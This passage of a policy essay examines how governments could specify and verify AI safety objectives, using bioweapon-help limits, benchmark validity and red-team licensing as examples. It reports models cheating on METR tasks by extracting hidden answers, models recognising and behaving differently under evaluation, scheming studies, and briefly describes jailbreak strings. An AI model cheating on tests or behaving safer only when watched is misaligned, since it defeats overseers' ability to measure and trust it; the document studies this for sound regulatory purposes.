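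Others object that a society can't agree on how much a life is worth, how much future generations matter or how cautious to be. Koessler and colleagues answer that companies already make these choices implicitly whenever they release a model. This is a good reply, because refusing to choose a number doesn't prevent anyone from taking the risk and leaves the choice to people nobody elected.

Governments also can't easily copy an acceptable level of risk from other industries. Many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to about 1 in a million a year, but the yearly probability they accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Shipping regulators used aviation to work out how much benefit should justify one death, and they measured that benefit by airlines' revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure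 of AI's benefit if much of that benefit comes from scientific discoveries that don't add to the developer's revenue.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) continued this work by bringing together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to plan standard risk tiers for advanced AI. It recommended numerical tiers where possible and systematic qualitative modelling elsewhere, and left a complete standard for later. This is a reasonable compromise, but biological attacks, where a vague objective would be most dangerous, are among the risks most likely to need qualitative modelling.

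### A limit on help with biological weapons

Suppose a government wants private regulators to limit the help that their clients' models give to people making biological weapons. It could write the objective in any of these forms, which adapt the real examples above:

- **Realised harm:** No client's model may materially contribute to a biological attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.
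- **Capability:** A client may release a model that could help somebody create a biological weapon only with stricter safeguards.
- **Safeguards:** Each client's model must refuse at least 95 percent of prohibited questions about biological weapons and at most 5 percent of permitted biology questions.
- **Overall risk:** Each client must keep the yearly risk of a biological attack involving its model at an acceptable level.

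The table compares them against the five parts of a precise objective. Blanks marked "science" need better knowledge to fill, and those marked "values" need a political choice.

| Part | Realised harm | Capability | Safeguards | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Blank: size of attack (values) | Blank: which help to prohibit (values) | Blank: size of attack (values) |
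| Measure | Casualties, but blank for the model's contribution (science) | Blank: unit of help (science) | Share of questions refused | Probability per year |
| Threshold | No such attacks, but blank for the tolerable chance of one (values) | Blank: how much help is too much (values) | 95 and 5 percent | Blank: "acceptable" (values) |
| Evidence | Blank before an attack (science) | Blank: a test that predicts real help (science) | A question bank, but blank for its link to real attackers (science) | Blank: a reliable estimate (science) |
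| Party bound | Each client, but blank for the private regulator (values) | Same | Same | Same |

The last row is the same throughout because all four forms bind the developers and leave open when a private regulator has failed.

A rough calculation shows how the forms are related. Suppose two people a year seriously try to make a biological weapon. Without AI, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. With unrestricted help from a certain model, the chance is 1 in 100. The model's safeguards stop nine attempts in ten to get that help. (All these figures are invented.) The model then adds:

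2 × 0.1 × (0.01 − 0.001) = 0.0018 successful attacks a year

This is about one extra attack every 560 years. A capability threshold refers to the difference between 0.01 and 0.001, which is how much the model helps an attacker. A safeguard target refers to the 0.1, the share of attempts that get through. A limit on overall risk refers to the product of all the factors. An objective about realised harm can be assessed only after an attack has happened.

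If the government allows an added risk of up to 1 in 1,000 a year, this client fails. Suppose its private regulator makes it improve the safeguards until they stop 99 attempts in 100. The added risk falls to about 1 in 5,600, and the client then passes. But if 20 people a year are trying instead of two, the client fails again, although neither the model nor the safeguards have changed.

A private regulator can't control the number of would-be attackers and has no good way to estimate it. The government's intelligence agencies know more, though perhaps not much. So the government could supply one estimate for every private regulator to use, and judge each regulator on the parts of the calculation that its rules can affect. The estimate might be badly wrong, but no regulator could gain by choosing a convenient one.

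### Missing science and unsettled values

Research could answer some of the open questions in a safety objective that a legislature can't settle by vote. Experiments can measure how much a model improves a novice's laboratory work, and skilled testers can measure how much effort it takes to get past a safeguard.

Other gaps in the objective would remain even if the science were perfect. Researchers might establish that a stricter filter would prevent one attack in a thousand years and block 50,000 legitimate questions a year, but they still couldn't tell the government whether to accept that trade-off. California's definition involves a similar choice. If 50 casualties and $1 billion are meant to be equally bad, the definition implies a value of about $20 million for each death or serious injury, and no experiment could show that figure to be right.

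Numbers can make a choice about values look like a scientific finding. Choosing a 95 percent refusal rate over 99 percent depends partly on how well filters work, but also on whose inconvenience or danger matters more. Similarly, scientists can calculate a model's added risk with or without competitors' models in the baseline, but the government must choose which result to use.

When the size of a risk is uncertain, deciding how to respond takes both evidence and a value judgment. Suppose experts' estimates of a yearly risk run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Better evidence might narrow the range. Until it does, someone has to decide whether to act on the middle of the range or its pessimistic end, and that choice depends on how the government weighs a needless restriction against a preventable disaster.

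A government could set the values now, without waiting for the science: a tolerable yearly probability, the number of casualties that makes an attack count, and the share of legitimate questions that a safeguard may block. Ministers would probably hate doing this because they would have to announce that some chance of mass death was acceptable, but American nuclear regulators did so in 1986.

The usual alternative is to ask experts whether they have "high confidence" that a model is safe enough, as Hadfield and Clark propose for biological risk. The experts would have to fill in both kinds of blank, but their expertise qualifies them to fill in only one.

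## Whether current tests measure what an objective names

Even a government that fully specifies a safety objective still depends on the test used to check whether it has been met. A test is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, and reliable if it gives the same result when repeated. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy is reliable but not a valid measure of weight.

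An enforceable threshold needs a test that gives different teams similar results and measures the ability the objective names. Suppose a private regulator's licence requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 40 on a test of hacking ability. If one team gets 30 and another gets 55 from the same model, the regulator can cite whichever result suits it. If every team gets 30 but the test has little to do with hacking, the regulator can keep its licence without making anyone safer.

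*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) splits validity into three questions: whether a test measures the intended property, whether its setting resembles real use, and which conclusions its results can support. Recent tests of leading AI models have had problems with all three, and with reliability.

### One model, three time horizons

METR rates AI models by their time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task would take a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks. The more than 100 tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

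The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method the task prohibited. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
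|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a law requires stricter safeguards for models with a time horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol falls below that threshold under METR's usual rule and above it under the other two. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

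Each rule is open to a reasonable objection. Counting the attempt as a success probably overstates the model's ability, because copying the answer doesn't show that it can do the work. Counting it as a failure understates that ability if the model could have done the task without cheating. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

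Under METR's usual rule, cheating lowers a model's score, so if a law about dangerous abilities used that rule, a developer could escape the stricter safeguards because its model had misbehaved. Some of the cheating involved breaking into hidden parts of the test, which itself takes hacking skill. A legal threshold would need a scoring rule that is fixed in advance and suits the danger. It would also need fixed instructions for the model, because METR believes their wording affects how often models cheat.

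METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. That is a sensible use of expert judgment, but a licensing office couldn't present the conclusion to a court as a measurement.

### Faulty questions

A good scoring rule doesn't help if the questions are wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies have used since 2024 to compare their models. Each problem comes from a real bug report. The model writes a fix without seeing the grading tests, and the problem counts as solved only if the fix passes all of them.

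OpenAI had three experts check each of 1,699 candidate problems for this set and remove those that looked unfair. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of 138 problems that one of its models had failed to solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent, or 82 problems, which is about a sixth of the full set. In one of them, the grading tests require a function name that the problem description never mentions, so a model could fix the bug and still fail.

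Models had also seen some of the answers. The problems come from public code, which developers use for training. Every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro.

In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the new test's 731 public problems. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. A forum post about a separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable problems at 15 to 24 percent.

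The faults can push scores in either direction. The best models had reached 80.3 percent on SWE-bench Pro, or about 587 of its 731 problems. If 249 problems are broken, only 482 are sound, so at least 105 of those successes were on broken problems. Some of the grading tests were so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models cheated by copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

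A licence condition based on a test has to specify the version of the question set, who can correct the questions, and whether a correction reopens old results. Suppose safeguards are compulsory for models that solve 75 percent of a test, and a developer releases a model without them because it solved 70 percent. An audit then finds that a third of the answers marked wrong were correct and that the questions were faulty. The model's real score was 80 percent, so it should have had safeguards, even though the developer and the private regulator both followed the rules.

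Keeping test questions secret would make it harder for models to learn the answers, which is partly why OpenAI now favours privately written tests. But outsiders can't check secret questions. An independent programmer could audit SWE-bench Pro because its problems were public. A private regulator about to lose its licence would demand to see the questions too.

### Tests that wear out

Even a sound test may not stay useful for long. A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. On SWE-bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

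Faulty questions can make scores level off well below 100 percent. In the six months before the audit of SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent, and OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the questions. If no model could solve the 82 faulty problems without having seen the answers, a model that hadn't seen them could score at most about 84 percent. A legal threshold of 90 percent would then never apply to such a model, however capable it was.

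If a legislature takes a year to pass a bill, every new model could easily pass the bill's test by the time it becomes law. A capability threshold would still work, since those models would need the required safeguards, but the test would no longer show whether next year's model was much more dangerous than this year's. It would be safer for the law to name the ability to be measured and let an agency replace the test, as long as the agency has to show how the old and new scores compare.

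### From a high score to a working laboratory

Even if the questions are fair, everyone agrees on the scoring and the test isn't saturated, a high score only shows what the model can do by itself. The government wants to know how much the model would help a person do harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. Leading models were already beating experts on written biology tests, but nobody knew whether they could make a beginner competent in a real laboratory.

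The experiment's 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had very little laboratory experience. The researchers divided them at random into two groups. Both could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their results didn't know who had used AI.

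The main measure, chosen in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further through the steps. Hong and colleagues later pooled the data and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

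These results don't prove that AI is useless to a beginner. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since models and people's skill at using them will both improve. On the other hand, the participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, whereas an attacker would have to set one up.

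The trial shows why an objective that sets a legal threshold must also specify who carries the burden of proof. Suppose a licence forbids models that more than double a novice's chance of success. On the main measure, the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The private regulator would fail if it had to prove that its clients are under the limit, because the true figure could be above 2, but it would pass if the government had to prove that they are over it.

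The objective would also have to specify which users' success counts. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can spot a model's mistakes and ask better follow-up questions, which novices often can't do. A model that barely helps an undergraduate might therefore greatly help someone with a biology degree who intends harm.

Nobody could run a trial like this before every release. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models before the eight weeks were over, and the results appeared six months later. It would be more practical to run occasional trials and use them to check which scores on cheaper written tests correlate with success in a laboratory.

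### Models that recognise a test

Like Volkswagen's diesel cars, language models can often recognise a test, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness.

For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which records came from tests. They scored each model on how likely it was to rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family.

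A model that can recognise a test when asked won't necessarily behave differently during one. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published stronger evidence that behaviour can change. They trained models not to scheme, meaning not to secretly pursue aims that the people in charge wouldn't approve of. As Vishwarupe and colleagues recount, the training reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation. Covert behaviour rose when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about their situation and fell when they inserted thoughts about being tested. So part of the apparent improvement may have come from models noticing the test.

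The evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. It described the effects on the behaviour of another model, Opus 4.8, as "only modest". *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39 percent of the others. But an obvious hazard might make a model both more suspicious and more careful, which would produce the same gap. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test, considered refusing, and then carried out the hazardous instruction.

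Researchers disagree about how much it matters when a model recognises that it is being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link models' statements that they are being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that found little effect on behaviour. The latter paper also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

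When an objective sets a threshold, even an occasional large effect of the test setting would be serious. In an example adapted from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a licence allows a model to scheme in at most 10 percent of cases. The model schemes in 5 percent of test cases, so it passes. But if the test setting lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the model schemes in 25 percent of cases in real use. Running more of the same tests would give a more precise estimate of the test rate but would not reveal the higher rate in real use.

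An objective would therefore need a rule about how closely the test must resemble real use. One option is to compare how often a model mentions being tested during safety tests with how often it does so in ordinary use. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model's developer made this comparison and found similar rates except in tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. A licence could set a maximum gap between the two rates.

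However, a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs of recognition in a model's internal workings in about 26 percent of SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with under 1 percent of real conversations. A developer could also meet a limit on spoken test awareness by training its model not to mention tests. Similarly, METR says that if future models show much less misbehaviour, testers might have to worry that the models have learned to hide it.

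Measures of awareness also have reliability problems. Li and colleagues found that 11 percent of the variation in models' ratings of real-use records came from which model had produced the record, and that this could change which models ranked as most aware. A licence that limited awareness would need to specify the comparison data as well as the questions.

### Where the results are steady enough

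A test needs to be more precise when the result is closer to the threshold. METR estimated the time horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at between 75 and 350 minutes. The top of that range is almost five times the bottom, but the model would be far below a 40-hour threshold at either end. METR could call it a low-risk improvement without a more precise estimate.

Evaluators can also agree well on narrow questions. *SayDo* used an AI classifier to decide whether a model had suspected it was being tested, then checked the classifier's decisions with revised instructions and with a classifier from a different model family. Agreement was between 0.85 and 0.92, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The biology trial had few successes to count, but its way of counting them was sound because laboratory instruments measured most of the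 results, so nobody had to decide whether a participant's work looked good enough.

A test that reveals a danger is usually more trustworthy than one that finds nothing. If a model completes a difficult cyberattack in a test without cheating, it has the ability, whether or not it detected that it was being tested. If it fails, it may lack the ability, have underperformed on purpose, or have received poor instructions from the testers. A government can therefore rely on tests more safely to impose safeguards than to excuse a developer from having any.

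### Enforcing some criteria now and others later

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting verification before evaluation methods are mature, by separating the criteria that evaluators can already check from those that have no reliable method yet. A standards body would set minimum requirements, and further obligations would phase in as methods improve. An independent verification organization (IVO) would have to disclose when no reliable method exists for a question, and would be allowed to conclude that the evidence was insufficient.

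For an objective about biological weapons, the division might look something like this:

| Evaluators can check now | Still needs a reliable method |
|---|---|
| Whether the developer tested the model with its safeguards off | Whether the test scores predict real help in a laboratory |
| How often the model refuses a fixed set of dangerous questions | How often determined attackers would get an answer |
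| Whether a skilled team got past the safeguards in a set number of hours | The yearly risk of an attack |

To move a criterion from the right column to the left, someone has to show that the method works. Kalkar and colleagues point to fields where this is routine. American drug regulators expect data showing that a testing procedure suits its purpose, and nuclear regulators compare computer predictions of accidents with experiments. Under the proposal, validation institutions such as universities and measurement institutes would do similar studies for AI.

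This is better than putting an unreliable number into law and losing the first court case about it. But most of what the public cares about is in the right column, and the left column mostly describes tests and safeguards. Kalkar and colleagues would start by judging IVOs on their expertise and quality management, since officials can verify those now. An IVO could do well on both and still have clients with dangerous models.

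The second group of criteria could also take a very long time to come into force. Private regulators and their clients would have a strong incentive to argue that a method wasn't ready, because no one can lose a licence over a criterion that isn't in force. The government could make such delay harder by defining "ready" in advance. It might require that two independent teams reach the same verdict on at least nine models in ten, and that the results predict something outside the test, such as success in a laboratory trial.

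The government would also have to decide whether a developer may release a model when the finding is "insufficient evidence". If it allows release, the developer benefits whenever a danger is hard to measure. If it forbids release, it might have to block every leading model, given current methods.

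## Stating the objective as a principle and letting experts interpret it

A government that can't yet write a precise safety objective could still start licensing private regulators. It could state the objective as a principle, appoint experts to decide what it means in each case, and add numbers as people learn to measure the danger. Courts have long interpreted phrases like "reasonable care" case by case. The policy writer Dean Ball would begin without government targets, but Hadfield and Clark want an objective from the start.

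### Licensing red teams for bioweapons risk

Hadfield and Clark use the example of red teaming, in which testers pose as attackers and try to get harmful help from a model. Developers already do this themselves, and some also hire outside organisations.

The government first announces when it will license red-teaming companies and when every frontier model developer must have a contract with one. It then sets up an expert group as the licensing agency. An applicant must show that its work "warrants high confidence" that a model is not vulnerable to state-of-the-art attacks. The relevant attacks are those that would help non-state actors, such as terrorists, produce biological weapons listed by the US Centers for Disease Control.

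The experts decide what counts as "high confidence", "not vulnerable" and "state-of-the-art". They give early guidance, rule on the first applications, and re-examine the licensed companies, perhaps often at first. Hadfield and Clark expect them to add more detailed requirements or metrics over time.

This principle applies to the private regulator's own work, so it avoids the problem of deciding when a client's failure counts against its regulator. Expert interpretation can also make up for careless drafting. The principle refers to "toxins", but most of the agents on the American list are bacteria and viruses. A lawyer could argue that the licence doesn't cover smallpox because it is a virus, but no biologist in the group would accept that reading.

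Suppose two companies apply. One has ten biologists who spend 500 hours questioning a model. The other uses software to try a million variations of each question, including some with strings of seemingly meaningless characters that can make a model answer what it would otherwise refuse. Neither finds a weakness. The group might tell the first company to add automated attacks and the second to hire biologists, because software may not recognise a workable laboratory method. Later applicants would know to offer both, and after a few years the group could publish a minimum number of expert hours and a list of required attacks.

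It could also turn "high confidence" into a number. Suppose half of all models have a serious weakness, and a company finds it 80 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the company reports no weakness, the chance that the model has one anyway is:

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17 percent

A clean report therefore warrants about 83 percent confidence. If the company found 95 percent of weaknesses, that would rise to about 95 percent. The group could measure the share a company finds by planting weaknesses in test models. To show with the usual level of statistical confidence that it finds at least 95 percent, a company would have to find 59 planted weaknesses in a row. Planted weaknesses might be easier to find than real ones, but the test results would still be much better evidence than a description of the company's methods.

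### When a vague objective is cheaper

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analysed the economics of this choice. He distinguished rules, whose content is set before anyone acts (such as a speed limit of 30 miles an hour), from standards, whose content is set afterwards (such as when a court decides whether a driver's speed was reasonable). By this definition, "high confidence" is a standard.

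A rule costs more to write than a standard because the government has to investigate the problem first, but a standard costs more each time somebody uses it because companies have to guess what it means and officials have to work it out. Rules are therefore better value for conduct that happens often and in similar forms, and standards for conduct that is rare or varied. Kaplow treats the level of detail as a separate issue, since a rule can be one line or 300 pages long.

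If a metric costs F to develop and saves d on every decision, the principle is cheaper as long as the government makes fewer than F ÷ d decisions before the metric goes out of date. Suppose a metric for red teaming costs £5 million to develop, and cuts the cost of a decision from £200,000 to £20,000. The break-even point is:

£5,000,000 ÷ £180,000 ≈ 28 decisions

A group that reviews five companies twice a year makes 20 decisions in two years. If new models make the metric useless after two years, the principle is cheaper. If the metric lasts five years, the group makes 50 decisions and the metric is cheaper. (The figures are invented.)

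This calculation leaves out the harm from mistakes, which could easily matter more than the cost of meetings. A dangerous model might pass a hastily chosen metric or be approved by a confused panel. A principle also gives companies more room for strategy, because they know their own costs better than officials do and can exaggerate how much a strict interpretation would hurt them.

A further difficulty for frontier AI is that a principle is most economical when there are few cases to decide, but experts who decide few cases take a long time to establish what it means.

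### Contracts with gaps

Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts. A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every possible situation. Nobody can write one, so real contracts have gaps.

The same difficulty arises when people try to specify what an AI system should do. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that a complete contract with a language model would need a correctly defined reward for every pair of input and output, and there are far too many pairs for anyone to do this. In a simpler case, a robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room has no reason to go round a vase in its way. A human worker would go round it without being told, because law and custom fill the gaps in an employment contract.

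A private regulator's licence is also an incomplete contract, and the expert group would fill its gaps much as a court does. Shared professional habits would help, since experienced security testers have some idea of what thorough testing looks like. But AI red teaming is new, so it has fewer settled habits than building or medicine.

Deliberately leaving the licence incomplete can even be the better choice. If it specified only what was easy to count, such as hours of testing, companies would put in the hours but skimp on skill. Under a standard of "high confidence", the experts can penalise that even if they didn't predict it.

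### The safety case after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. A public inquiry under Lord Cullen recommended that every operator produce a safety case, a written argument, with evidence, that the operator has identified the possible causes of a major accident and controlled the risks. Britain made safety cases compulsory in 1992. An operator can't run a platform unless the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has accepted its safety case.

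The operator must show that it has made the risks "as low as reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal had interpreted "reasonably practicable" in 1949, in a case about a miner's death, though the phrase sounds about as vague as "high confidence". Under that interpretation, an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

Engineers can apply this test with arithmetic. Suppose a blast wall would last 20 years and halve the yearly chance of an explosion that kills 30 people, from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000. It would save 30 × 0.0001 × 20 = 0.06 lives on average. If each life counts as £2 million, the wall is worth £120,000. An operator could refuse to build it for £4 million, 33 times the benefit, but would struggle to justify refusing at £150,000. No fixed ratio of cost to benefit determines when an operator may refuse, so operators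 and inspectors argue about the cases in between. HSE guidance also sets an outer limit of about 1 in 1,000 a year on a worker's risk of death.

HSE employs specialists to assess the cases and inspect the platforms. It can reject a case, order work to stop or prosecute. In court, the operator has to prove that it couldn't reasonably have done more, so it loses if the evidence is unclear.

British waters haven't seen another platform disaster on the same scale in the 38 years since. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence that the change worked than it looks. There had been one such disaster in about 21 years of production before the change. Even if that rate had not changed, a 38-year gap would happen by chance about one time in six.

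The method has also failed badly elsewhere. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, even though the fleet had a recent safety case. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible for the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. An independent adviser had endorsed their work without checking it properly. The expert group could repeat the adviser's mistake if it received long reports from red-teaming companies and had no time to test them.

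### Principles in British finance

The Financial Services Authority (FSA) regulated British finance until 2013 and was one of the best-known supporters of regulation by principles. It had eleven broad principles for businesses, including a duty to act with integrity. *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2010) explains why the FSA favored this approach. Detailed rules had failed to stop companies mis-selling financial products. The FSA expected principles to cope better with changing markets, and senior managers could actually read them. It also hoped that companies would pay more attention to the purpose of the rules and less to their wording. Politicians supported the approach partly because London was competing with New York for business.

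The FSA still accompanied its principles with several thousand pages of rules. It cut its own rules on money laundering to two pages, but only by relying on guidance from an industry group. It also began to confirm other industry guidance, which companies could then cite as a "shield" against enforcement. If an expert group confirmed industry guidance on red teaming in the same way, the companies it licensed would soon be writing the definition of "high confidence".

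Private regulators would have a strong reason to want a definition. Black describes "interpretative risk", the danger that a company reads a principle one way and the regulator or a court later reads it another way. If the regulator punishes every such mistake, companies demand detailed rules, and regulation by principles fails. In a regulatory market, a private regulator that guesses wrong could lose its licence and its whole business. The expert group would therefore need milder penalties for honest misreadings, such as a warning or a new licence condition, and would need to reserve revocation for companies that ignored its guidance or misled it.

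Principles can still support serious penalties. In 2005 the FSA made Citigroup pay £13.9 million over a burst of trading that disrupted the European government bond market. The FSA relied on its principles requiring skill, care and proper risk controls. In 2011 British banks argued in the High Court that the FSA couldn't use its principles to demand compensation from companies that had followed the specific rules on selling loan insurance. The banks lost, and lenders eventually paid customers more than £38 billion.

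The FSA did much worse with Northern Rock, a bank that relied heavily on short-term borrowing to fund its mortgages and suffered a run in September 2007. The FSA's internal review found that it had assigned too few supervisors to the bank and hadn't scrutinized it enough. After the financial crisis, the FSA began to call itself "outcomes-focused". Black notes that it kept its eleven principles but changed how it supervised companies. Hector Sants, its chief executive, wanted supervisors to be "braver" and more intrusive, and to consider where a company's decisions were leading. Black adds that detailed rules didn't work particularly well in the crisis either. The episode is therefore good evidence that principles need active supervisors, but it gives little reason to think that more detailed rules would have saved the banks.

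The table compares both regimes with the group that Hadfield and Clark propose.

| | Offshore platforms | British finance before 2008 | Bioweapons group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreters | Specialists who assess every safety case | A large staff, spread thinly at some banks | A new group of experts |
| Case history | Court rulings since 1949 | Published penalties, guidance and thousands of pages of rules | None at the start |
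| Sanctions | Rejection of the case, orders to stop work, prosecution | Fines and loss of permission to trade | Licence conditions, suspension or revocation |
| Signs of error | Leaks and small fires | Complaints and losses, sometimes years late | Successful attacks on tested models, if anyone reports them |

The sanctions are similar, but the expert group would start with no case history and would get much less feedback on its mistakes. An expert who wrongly approves a red-teaming company may never find out, whereas an inspector who accepts a weak safety case may see a gas leak the following year.

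Trust would be another problem. Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, argues that principles can help create trust between a regulator and companies, but that they need some trust to work. Officials would have an obvious reason to distrust a private regulator that depends on developers for its income. The legal scholar Robert Baldwin recommends clear rules over negotiation for companies that don't know what they should do and wouldn't want to do it anyway.

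### Who decides what "high confidence" means

If the government has to recruit experts to interpret the objective, it seems to need the technical knowledge that private regulators were supposed to supply. Hadfield and Clark concede that recruiting these experts would still be difficult.

The experts would only have to judge the tests, not invent them. But they can't notice that a company has left out an important attack unless they know the attack exists, and many of the people who know about such attacks work for AI developers or red-teaming companies. If the government borrows these people, they will be judging former colleagues and possible future employers, but if it relies only on outsiders, their knowledge of attacks may be months out of date.

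The experts' knowledge also doesn't entitle them to choose between 83 and 95 percent confidence, since the higher figure means more testing, later releases and higher costs. If they decide this alone, the scheme recreates the democratic deficit.

Hadfield and Clark's discussion of discrimination suggests a reply. An ISO document on bias in AI offers engineers a set of statistical measures. Discrimination law instead relies on specialised regulators, judges and juries, who apply concepts such as disparate impact to the facts of a case. Hadfield and Clark consider them legitimate because they are ultimately accountable to democratic oversight. Unlike an ISO committee, the expert group could be legitimate for the same reason, since a minister could replace its members, a legislature could overrule its interpretation, and a company could appeal to a court.

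That gives the group a much better legal claim to decide than an industry committee has. It gives the public less control in practice, because people can only object to decisions they know about. Judges normally publish their reasons, which lets critics challenge them and helps everyone else predict the next case. A group that dealt with biological weapons couldn't publish the attack that worked or the answer the model gave, so much of its case history would be secret. The public would probably also be left out of the discussions that settled what the principle meant. Black observes that regulators settle what principles mean through repeated conversations with companies and their advisers, and rarely with consumers.

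Ministers could keep control of the value judgment by setting the required level of confidence themselves and letting the experts decide what evidence meets it. The experts could publish their criteria without the dangerous details, which a legislative committee with security clearance could examine.

### Changing the objective without ruining the licence

The experts will change their interpretation as they learn, but private regulators won't invest in better tests if a new interpretation could make those tests worthless at any moment. Economists call this the hold-up problem, in which one party spends money first and the other can then fill the gaps in the contract to its own advantage.

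Suppose a company spends £10 million on testing tools that earn £3 million a year after running costs. If there is a 40 percent chance at the end of each year that the group makes the tools useless, they will last two and a half years on average and earn £7.5 million. The company won't build them. If the group has to give two years' notice of any change, the expected earnings rise to £13.5 million, and the investment makes sense. (This ignores interest, and the numbers are invented.)

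But two years is too long to wait if somebody publishes a new way past every model's safeguards next week. Because the principle requires companies to test against "state-of-the-art" attacks, they would have to add the new method without any change to the objective. The group could set a short deadline for this and keep the long notice period for changes that companies couldn't reasonably expect, such as a higher required detection rate or a different kind of test. Similarly, in British safety law, "reasonably practicable" has kept the same basic meaning since 1949, while operators have to update their safety cases as platforms and engineering knowledge change.

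New criteria should also apply only to future work. A company that tested a model properly under last year's criteria shouldn't lose its licence because the group has since raised them. The model may still need another test, and the government would have to say in the licence who pays for it.

Hadfield and Clark worry that after a prominent accident, legislators might suddenly start dictating detailed methods and push private regulators aside. Developers who expect this have less reason to cooperate with private regulators. A law could require an independent inquiry before any permanent change and allow temporary emergency orders in the meantime. But a later legislature could repeal that requirement, so private regulators would always face some political risk.

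Looser criteria don't threaten the companies' investments, so the companies don't need a notice period. The government should still announce looser criteria in advance and invite objections, because the developers and private regulators who talk to the group every week would all have reasons to welcome the change.

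## What laws and bills tell verifiers to check

Virginia, Connecticut, Illinois and California all passed laws on independent verification of AI between April and September 2026, and Congress has a bill on the subject. Virginia's law only orders a study. The other three call for verifiers to check something, which requires someone to name the harm, choose how to measure it and decide how much is too much. None of these laws sets a limit on how much risk a model may pose, so any limit comes from the verifier or the developer.

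### A process without a goal

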